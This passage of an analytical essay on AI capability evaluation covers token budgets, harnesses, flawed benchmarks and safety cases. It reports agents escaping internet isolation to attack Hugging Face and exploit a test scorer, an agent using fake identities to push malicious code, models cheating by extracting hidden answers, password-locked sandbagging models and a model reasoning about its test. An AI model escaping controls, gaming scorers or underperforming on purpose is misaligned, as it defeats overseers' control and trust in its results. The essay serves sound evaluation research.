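In the same incident, an agent also tried to obtain an opportunity from a person by using fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer's refusal stopped the attempt, but a single refusal is weak evidence about how other maintainers would respond. AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on internet access, so that less would depend on what an agent chose to do.

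#### The agents obtained the opportunity

The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology, is the clearest case of agents obtaining a missing opportunity for themselves. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that its models had circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had reason to doubt that these controls would hold, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments.

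The research nonprofit METR published its findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them eventually took part in the attack.

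Their aim is less certain. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. According to METR's later account, as described in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents were trying to learn how to exploit the automated system that scored their work, and the attack became part of this research. On either account, they broke into Hugging Face to get a better result on the test.

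METR's account warrants caution. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. METR also used AI models to analyse the records, and its chief scientist called their analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning, which could easily distort conclusions about motive.

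The attack also differs from the simple chain above, in which one system completes every step alone. When agents share messages and files, a step that one completes can create an opportunity for all the others. AISI saw this on a small scale in its own test, where later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A group may therefore reach things that none of its members could reach alone, and testing one agent at a time would not reveal this.

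Some agents in both incidents also had reason to look for another route. The Greek outlet Newsbeast, in *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, reports METR's finding that OpenAI had accidentally set the communicating agents an impossible task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. Seemingly impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, since AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

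The three kinds of mistake can occur in a single incident. Anthropic's models had an internet connection from the start, but they still had to gain access to the organisations' systems. Newsbeast reports that many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the test, so the test's scope was also a limit that nothing enforced. We therefore have to ask about each step separately. A careful check of which connections were open would have caught Anthropic's error, but OpenAI also needed to know which connections its agents could open for themselves.

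## Time, token and compute limits

An AI system can have every tool, file and permission a task requires and still fail because it runs out of tokens, time or money. Its *inference budget* is the limit on how much of these it may use while it runs. It isn't obvious whether such a limit removes an opportunity or is part of the action we are asking about.

Suppose a student runs out of time in a history exam with one essay unwritten. We would say that she had no time to write it, much as we might say that she had no paper. But we wouldn't make the same excuse for a sprinter who takes eleven seconds to run 100 metres. He cannot run 100 metres in ten seconds, even though he would have reached the line with one more second.

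As with tools, it matters whether the missing condition would supply what the agent is said to have. Another half-hour would not teach the student any history, but an extra second would supply the speed the sprinter is said to have. Some exams also test speed. If Honoré's typist needed two minutes to type sixty words, she would have little reason to object that the examiner had stopped her after one.

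### Writing the budget into the claim

The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to say that a system can do *A* *within* a budget *b*. Let *p*(*b*) be the proportion of the assessment circumstances in which the system, when it tries to do *A*, succeeds using no more than *b*. The system can do *A* within *b* if *p*(*b*) is as high as we require.

For example, suppose that *p* is 30% at one million tokens, 60% at five million and 85% at twenty million, and that we require 80%. An evaluator who allows one million tokens will report that the system cannot do the task, and one who allows twenty million will report that it can, even though they don't disagree about the system.

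The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's test suite. This estimate includes the token budget, the success rate and the circumstances of the assessment.

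The unit of the budget also matters. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 Mini costs $0.75 per million tokens it reads and $4.50 per million it writes, so the same number of tokens can cost six times as much in one run as in another. A budget in dollars avoids this problem but buys more whenever prices fall, even if the model hasn't changed. A budget in hours allows more computation on faster computers.

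Finally, having a budget of *b* is different from using only *b* out of a larger budget. A student who knows she has one hour will write a short essay. If she has three, she may spend the first hour planning and have nothing to hand in at the end of it. *LLM Complexity* (2026) measures accuracy at different budgets by generating one long piece of reasoning per problem, up to 16,000 tokens, cutting it off at various points, and making the model answer from what it has so far. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the extra tokens, since every budget shares the same opening. But if the model had been told at the start that it had only 1,000 tokens, it might have reasoned differently.

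### What a stopped run shows

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, with a fixed token limit for each. The model solves 40, so it scores 40%. On another 45, it is still working when it reaches the limit, and on the remaining 15, it submits a wrong answer before reaching the limit.

This score accurately measures what the model did within the cap, but it is a poor estimate of what the model would do with a larger budget. If the evaluator let every run continue, the model might also solve some of the 45 unfinished tasks. Assuming the 15 wrong answers stayed wrong, the score could then be anywhere from 40%, if none of the unfinished runs succeeded, to 85%, if all of them did.

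Leaving out the unfinished tasks and reporting 40 out of 55, or 73%, would usually overstate the model's ability, because the tasks that take longest are the most likely to hit the cap and are probably harder than average. The figure of 85% could also be too low, since with more tokens the model might have checked its 15 wrong answers and corrected a few.

Statisticians call observations like the 45 unfinished runs *right-censored*. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses *T* for the number of steps an agent needs to succeed at a task and *C* for the point at which someone stops it. If the agent succeeds before then, we learn *T*. Otherwise, we learn only that *T* is greater than *C*, and *T* could be infinite if the agent would never have succeeded.

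The idea is much older than AI agents. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on programs that solve logic problems, traces it to actuaries, who had to estimate lifespans from data that included people who were still alive. Leaving those people out, or assuming they all died on the day of the survey, would make lives look too short. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) makes the same point about computer programs. Researchers had commonly recorded runs stopped after 3,000 seconds as having finished in 3,000 seconds, which makes slow programs look faster than they are.

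Evaluations of AI systems can lose the information in a different way. *Thinking Costs Tokens* scores a run as incorrect if it exhausts its budget or produces invalid output. That makes sense for a study of what different designs achieve within a given budget, but a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether a design gave wrong answers or ran out of budget.

Lotan and colleagues propose continuing a random sample of the stopped runs, rather than all of them, and giving each result more weight to account for those left out. In the invented example, the evaluator could pick 15 of the 45 unfinished runs at random and give them ten times the budget. If five succeeded, each would count as three, and her best estimate for the whole set at the larger budget would be 40 + 15 = 55%. With so few runs, this estimate would be rough, but much more useful than knowing only that the rate is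 between 40% and 85%.

### Six models with larger budgets

The largest controlled comparison of budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It covers three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple software, which replaced older parts of a long run with a summary so that the model could continue beyond its context window. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right.

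The five benchmarks cover command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). For each benchmark, the table compares the six models' average score at a typical published budget with their average at the study's much larger budget. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

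| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

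The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath deserves caution. It was measured on only 12 tasks, so it amounts to about 1.4 tasks, and it varied a great deal between models.

The small gains have different explanations. On the two software benchmarks, the typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of related work, reports that going from one million to ten million tokens improved results on these benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the table because most of that improvement evidently comes below the budgets from which the table's gains are measured. On HealthBench, the study's budget was more than 600 times the typical one, but all six models stopped improving before reaching even the typical budget. Perhaps the results depended on whether the models already knew the relevant medicine, but McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that their software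 or grading method may be responsible.

They also recorded why each run ended, which allows the same calculation as in the invented example. When the software told models whether their answers were right, 65.8% of TerminalBench runs succeeded, 13.2% ran out of tokens, and 21.0% ended because the model kept giving essentially the same wrong answer. If the runs that ended in repeated wrong answers would have kept failing, a larger token budget could have raised the success rate to at most 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, 68.7% of runs succeeded and only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so under the same assumption a larger budget could have raised the success rate to at most 69.0%.

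These limits are less firm than they look, because the software ended a run when another language model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. A model that repeats itself three times may still change its approach on the tenth attempt. The limits still show how much an evaluator can learn by reporting why runs failed along with the score. Many results are published without even the limits. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 did not document a token budget and 47 did not document a time limit.

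Newer models usually gained more from the larger budgets. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than most of the others. So two models that score about the same at a low budget may score differently at a high one.

### AISI's cyber tests

Token budgets have made a particularly large difference in AISI's tests of hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run alongside the company Irregular, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on those tasks.

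AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds four points, going from 2.5 million to 40 million tokens takes four doublings and adds 16 points, and gaining another 16 would require raising the budget to 640 million. Further gains therefore become expensive, although a single attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates and that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity.

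AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on longer tasks. Researchers built two simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. One imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system and requires seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get the improvement. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the corporate network. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts.

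AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. AISI uses the cap because it makes results comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and always solved the sixth without it. Its failures on the sixth task under the cap were therefore not due to a lack of the general ability.

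AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and its later analysis suggests that the cap also distorts the trend. Tasks that take humans longer tend to require more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models would otherwise outperform older ones. For the best recent models, AISI estimates a time horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

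The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI explained the cap. Even so, a fixed cap seems to make comparisons fair because every model works under the same limit. But the results may be a poor guide to which model would do best under a much higher cap, or by how much.

### The Erdős problems at $300 and beyond

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each conjecture and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours.

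GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, at $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every failed attempt ran out of budget. None ended with a wrong answer, because a model can keep working after the checker rejects its proof. Astra's score of 3% is therefore a good measure of what it could do for $300 per problem, but the run alone does not establish an upper limit on what it could do with a larger budget.

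One of the failures shows that the unit of the budget can determine whether a result counts. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so the evaluation software used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra therefore had more to spend than Adamczewski and Bloom had intended, and they did not count its disproof of the first conjecture on the list, which cost $405. If OpenAI had set its prices a third lower, the same work would have cost $270 and raised the score to three out of 68.

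The mistake also affected Astra's budget tool, which showed that the model had spent only about $160 when it had spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the model paced itself accordingly and might have behaved differently if given the true figure. They therefore measured how often the model succeeded within $300 while pacing itself as if it had more money left.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. It failed all 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining 63, with two to five attempts at each. These failures are much better evidence of a limit than the original run, though only for budgets of about that size. We also can't attribute all of the improvement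 to the larger budgets, because Astra resolved two of the extra conjectures in only one of three attempts, and a second try at $300 might have been enough for some problems.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Other attempts had therefore solved at least 12 of the conjectures that Astra failed to resolve in Epoch AI's attempts. But the total of 17 combines different solvers and budgets, so we can't infer from it how many Astra would have resolved with more money.

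### Blind search

If *b* can be as large as we like, "can do *A* within *b*" excludes almost nothing. A program with no mathematical knowledge could write out every possible text file, starting with the shortest, and pass each one to the Lean checker. Given enough time, it would resolve every Erdős conjecture that has a proof or a disproof in Lean. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ files of 1,000 characters, so the program would not get far in the lifetime of the universe. But if *b* is unlimited, the program counts as able to do everything that GPT-6 Astra can do and a great deal more.

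Stating a budget mostly solves this problem, as it does the similar problem with "any hypothetical set of affordances". The program cannot resolve a single conjecture for $300, or even with all the money in the world. The objection still has some force when the search is short. A thief who knows nothing about a safe's four-digit code can open it by trying all 10,000 combinations, and an AI system may be able to make 10,000 attempts on a small budget.

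#### Efficiency

One reply is that having an ability requires doing the task more efficiently than by blind search. The thief needs about 5,000 attempts on average to find the code by blind search. Knowing that the code is the owner's year of birth, and that he was born between 1930 and 2009, reduces the average to about 40.

Efficiency in this sense must be measured against blind search, not against other people. Someone who takes an hour to do a long division can still divide if she gets the right answer by a sound method. Under an absolute standard, she would lack the ability because she is slow, when we could just say that she cannot solve the problem within ten minutes.

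Search becomes less blind by degrees, so there is no obvious point at which it turns into knowing what to do. A program that tries random characters is blind. One that tries only grammatical changes to the code is less blind, and one that tries only changes to the faulty function is less blind still.

Efficiency is also hard to separate from ability when a study caps token use. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts succeed, which is meant to exclude lucky successes. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks analysed this way, including AISI's cyber tasks, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. If an old model needs 12 million tokens for a task and a new one needs eight million, a study with a ten-million-token cap will record that only the new model solved it. Some of the gain in reach may therefore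 be a gain in efficiency, even where tokens per solved task did not fall significantly.

Irregular has proposed a more practical measure, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The cost per success is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra money goes mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the figure for GPT-6 Astra at roughly $10,000 per conjecture. Such a figure is useful even if we never decide how efficient a system must be to count as having an ability.

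#### Recognising a correct answer

A different reply is that someone who has an ability can tell when she has succeeded. Suppose a model lists a thousand possible answers to a question and one of them is right. If the model cannot identify it, we wouldn't say that the model can answer the question.

McFadyen and colleagues found that, on Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the software showed models whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when it did not. (They had removed the multiple-choice questions, since a model could work through the options until it hit the right one.) Even the 9.3 points may overstate the gain, because a run counted as a success if *any* of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.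 They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, so models on that benchmark tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

But recognition can't be the whole answer either. The program that tries every text file never accepts a bad proof, because the Lean checker tests each one. The checker is external to both the program and GPT-6 Astra, so that can't be the difference between them. Many competent people also rely on external signs that they have succeeded, such as a locksmith who listens for the click.

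The two replies work better together. Efficiency rules out the program that tries every file, and recognition rules out the student who writes down all four options in a multiple-choice test. The thief with 10,000 combinations to try passes the recognition test, because the safe opens, but fails the efficiency test. Yet she *can* open the safe if she has the whole night, so her lack of skill shouldn't reassure the owner. She can't open safes with longer codes, or safes that lock after three wrong attempts. It seems better to admit that blind search works on some tasks, and to say which ones and within what budget.

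### The repair that ran out of tokens

In the cut-off setting of the invoice example, the model found the faulty function but ran out of tokens before it could write the correction. We can conclude only that this attempt needed more than four thousand tokens, not whether five thousand would have been enough.

Extra tokens would not give the model information about where the fault was or how to correct it. If the firm wants to know whether the model can fix programs of this sort, the limit took away an opportunity, as the end of the exam did for the student. But suppose the firm has thousands of such programs and can use only four thousand tokens on each. Then it wants to know whether the model can fix them within that limit. The limit is part of the action, as the ten seconds are for the sprinter, and the model's attempt failed, at least for this program.

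If the model had been told about the token limit, it might have read only the part of the program that deals with dates and had enough tokens left for the correction. A cautious evaluator would therefore report both the limit and whether the model was told about it.

With a million tokens, the model might instead succeed by trial and error, because it can run the code to see whether a change worked. In the no-run setting, it would have no way to choose between the altered programs it produced. The search is also not entirely blind if the model has already found the right function, since finding it takes most of the skill. The greater risk is that the check is too easy to pass. If the model tests its changes only on the invoices for January, it may stop at one that adds the missing day in January and nowhere else. The program would then still give the wrong total for March, and a larger budget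 would help only if the model used some of it to test the other months.

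## What the result of an agent evaluation shows

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 faulty invoice programs, with permission to run and change them, and it repairs 90. The evaluator has chosen the assessment circumstances, which are the programs, tools, instructions and token limit. The model had an opportunity to act, so its successes show a specific ability in the test. They are also evidence of a general ability to repair similar programs in similar circumstances, since 90 flukes would be very unlikely. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of program. If all 100 programs had faults that appeared in months with 31 days, we learn little about whether the model could repair one that rounds its totals incorrectly.

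The ten failures are harder to interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a mistake in extracting the model's answer. The model may lack the competence to repair those ten programs. It may have had no opportunity to repair them, for instance because a file was missing. Or it may not have made a real attempt, because it refused, misread the request or tried to get a passing score another way.

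### Finding out why a model failed

An evaluator can start looking for the cause of a failure in the transcript, which records what the model wrote and did. It may show that the software returned an error whenever the model tried to open a file, or that the model declined the task in its first sentence. A transcript is less useful when the model appears to try and fails. The password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues trained could do their tasks, but an evaluator without the password would have seen only poor answers. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately perform below its ability, and METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

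The evaluator should also check that someone could solve the task in the environment the model had. Giving competent people exactly the instructions, files and tools the model received is a better check than having a reference solution that passes, because the person who wrote the solution may have known something that the instructions leave out.

If a condition seems to be missing, the evaluator can supply it and test again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people, not simply the percentage of games solved. When OpenAI's researchers read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, they found that the *harness*, the software that runs the model, discarded its private reasoning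 after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a method called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. Its weights stayed the same, and the restored reasoning was its own, so the new settings gave it no information about the games that it had not already worked out. Much of the original shortfall was therefore due to a lack of opportunity. We can't tell how much each setting contributed, because the published scores are only for both together.

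A retest is more informative when the model succeeds. If it succeeds, and the added condition did not do the task for it, the lack of that condition explains the earlier failure. If the model fails again, it may lack the competence, or something else may be missing. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimated at 48%, and either explanation could account for the difference.

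### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, has since tested a newer OpenAI model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on games outside the public set.

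| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for most of the gap. At maximum effort, switching to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points and lowered the cost from about $26,000 to about $17,000.

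The 99.9% result shows that Astra can learn these games when the software keeps its reasoning, so citing the 62.7% as evidence that it can't would be a mistake. The higher figure is also the better guide to how the model would play in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, since OpenAI says both use the same two settings.

Under the Standard harness, the model has a different task. It has to learn each game and also decide what to write down for later. Choosing good notes is then part of the competence being tested, so software that saved everything would do some of the task for the model. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

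The Standard harness also allows a fairer comparison between developers, because every model gets the same interface. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, still eight times as high.

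It is less clear which harness allows the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and in that respect the Provider Adapter seems closer to their situation.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from the history of open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

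In one problem, the model must change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it uses the type labels programmers add to their code. The original developers' repair included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests require a function with that name. The description doesn't mention it, so a model can solve the problem another way and still fail. Another problem is based on a repair that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

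A model may repair the fault described in its instructions and still fail the tests. If the action in question is repairing the fault, the model has succeeded and the score is wrong. If it is passing the tests, the model had no fair opportunity, because its instructions left out something it needed to know. The developers' own repair passes, but they wrote the tests to go with it. The model's failure is therefore not evidence of incompetence under either description.

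About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. We can't assume that the other 362 are flawed at the same rate, because OpenAI picked out the problems that o3 often failed.

Some models pass flawed tests because they recall the missing information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description omitted. The model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from a later version of the software. An equally skilled programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed.

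OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. These flaws may help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets barely improved scores on SWE-bench Pro, since an agent cannot use extra tokens to discover a requirement that appears only in hidden tests.

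Some flaws can raise a model's score, because tests that check too little let incomplete repairs pass, as a test on January's invoices alone would. Human reviewers thought insufficient checking was the most common issue in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents reviewing the tasks put the figure at 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points must come from broken ones.

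Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple way to guard against this on the older benchmark, by blocking network access and deleting all changes made after the original fault report.

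A blog post by the company Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the published repair in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, retrieval was involved in about 55 points of the original score, but restricting it lowered the score by only 14. The model could evidently pass most of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some of the repairs from training. A copied answer is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can do the task without copying.

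### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

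| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Whether successful cheating counts depends on which ability we mean to measure. It counts if we mean the ability to get the scorer to accept an answer. But the length of a task reflects how long people need to complete it, and finding a bug in the scorer might take them far less time, or more. So even someone who wanted to measure the model's ability to cheat would learn little from the figure of 270 hours.

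If the action is doing the task by permitted means, a cheating run is not a success. It may not be a failure of ability either, because a model that looks for the hidden answer from the start has not tried to write the program. This is a reason to exclude cheating runs, but the remaining runs are not a random sample. Excluding the cheating runs left METR without data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. A model may also cheat because it first tried permitted means and got stuck, and excluding that run would hide a real failure.

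METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is the best way to answer the practical question of how often the model does the job properly when given these instructions. That rate depends on the model's propensities as well as its competence. To measure competence alone, an evaluator would need to fix the bugs or change the instructions and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

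METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Tasks with no permitted solution can be useful for studying a model's propensities, though not for measuring its competence. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This result does not show that Astra was unable to do so.

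### From the test to the deployment

A system that succeeds in a test may fail in deployment if it has fewer affordances there, because its success may have depended on something the deployment lacks. The model in the invoice example repairs nine programs in ten when it can run them, but a firm that doesn't let it run code should expect about four in ten. A failure in the test is usually a better guide to such a deployment, because a model that made a real attempt with every tool and still failed will probably fail with fewer.

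If a system has more affordances in deployment than in the test, its successes are safer to extrapolate than its failures. It can still do whatever it did in the test, but its failures are a poor guide because the added affordances may let it succeed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% would have been a misleading forecast of how well it would play the same games in Codex.

These inferences can be wrong even when every other condition is the same, because extra resources can make a system do worse. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort. A model may also use an additional tool as a shortcut instead of doing the task, as happened with the records of past changes on SWE-bench Pro.

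Most deployments add some affordances to those in the test and remove others. An agent at the invoice firm might have access to years of correspondence with customers but no internet connection. The evaluator has to compare the conditions one at a time and repeat the test for any differences that seem likely to matter. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended an earlier conclusion about GPT-5 partly on the ground that there had been no risk-critical changes to affordances.

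ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra's score would therefore not reliably predict how well it works in an office, even with an identical harness.

### What a report should state

Readers can draw these inferences only if the report describes the test in enough detail. A report on the 100 invoice programs might read as follows:

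> We gave the model 100 programs, each with a fault, and let it run and change the code. It had no internet access, and we told it that it could use up to 100,000 tokens per program. A programmer checked every repair and judged that the model had corrected the fault in 90 of the programs. The firm's system provides the same files and token limit but does not let the model run code.

The action here is correcting the fault, as a programmer judges it, not just passing a set of tests. If the model had cheated in some runs, the report should also give the number of such runs and explain how the evaluator scored them. The assessment circumstances include the code, the permissions and the lack of internet access, and a full report would add the exact instructions and the harness. The budget is 100,000 tokens per program, and the model was told this limit.

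From the final sentence, the firm learns which conditions its deployment shares with the test and that it should not expect a 90% success rate. Evaluators often don't know where other people will use a model, but they can list the conditions its success seemed to depend on, so that others can later check whether a deployment shares them.

The 2025 framework by Carro and colleagues covers most of these points. It divides what I have called the action among its entries for the capability, the task and the evaluation criteria. It covers the assessment circumstances under the operational context (which includes the budget), the inputs and the prompting techniques. It also includes details that the invoice report omits, such as how much the results vary between repeated runs. If the same model repaired 80 programs on a second run, the firm should be less impressed by the original 90.

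The framework has no separate entry for the conditions that a deployment shares with the test, so an evaluator could complete every entry without mentioning the invoice firm's ban on running code. Carro and colleagues do distinguish *external validity*, which is how well the results predict behaviour outside the evaluation, from *internal validity*, which is whether the results are correct for the test setting itself. The ban raises a problem of external validity, while the flawed tests in SWE-bench are a problem of internal validity.

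## "It cannot" and "it has no opportunity" in arguments that a deployment is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. Many of these arguments depend on a claim that an AI system cannot do something. This may mean that the system lacks the competence or the opportunity to do it, and the two claims need different evidence.

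Suppose the owner of the invoice firm worries that the model will send the firm's money to a stranger. Her programmer might tell her that the model is hopeless at using the bank's website, or that the bank asks for a code from her phone before every payment and the model doesn't have the phone. She may find both answers equally comforting, but only the second stops being true if she reads the code out to the model.

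### The two arguments, premise by premise

The programmer's remark about the website is the start of an inability argument:

1. The harm requires the system to perform some action *A*.
2. The system would fail at *A* in every circumstance that it may plausibly meet, even if it tried.
3. Therefore, the system will not cause the harm.

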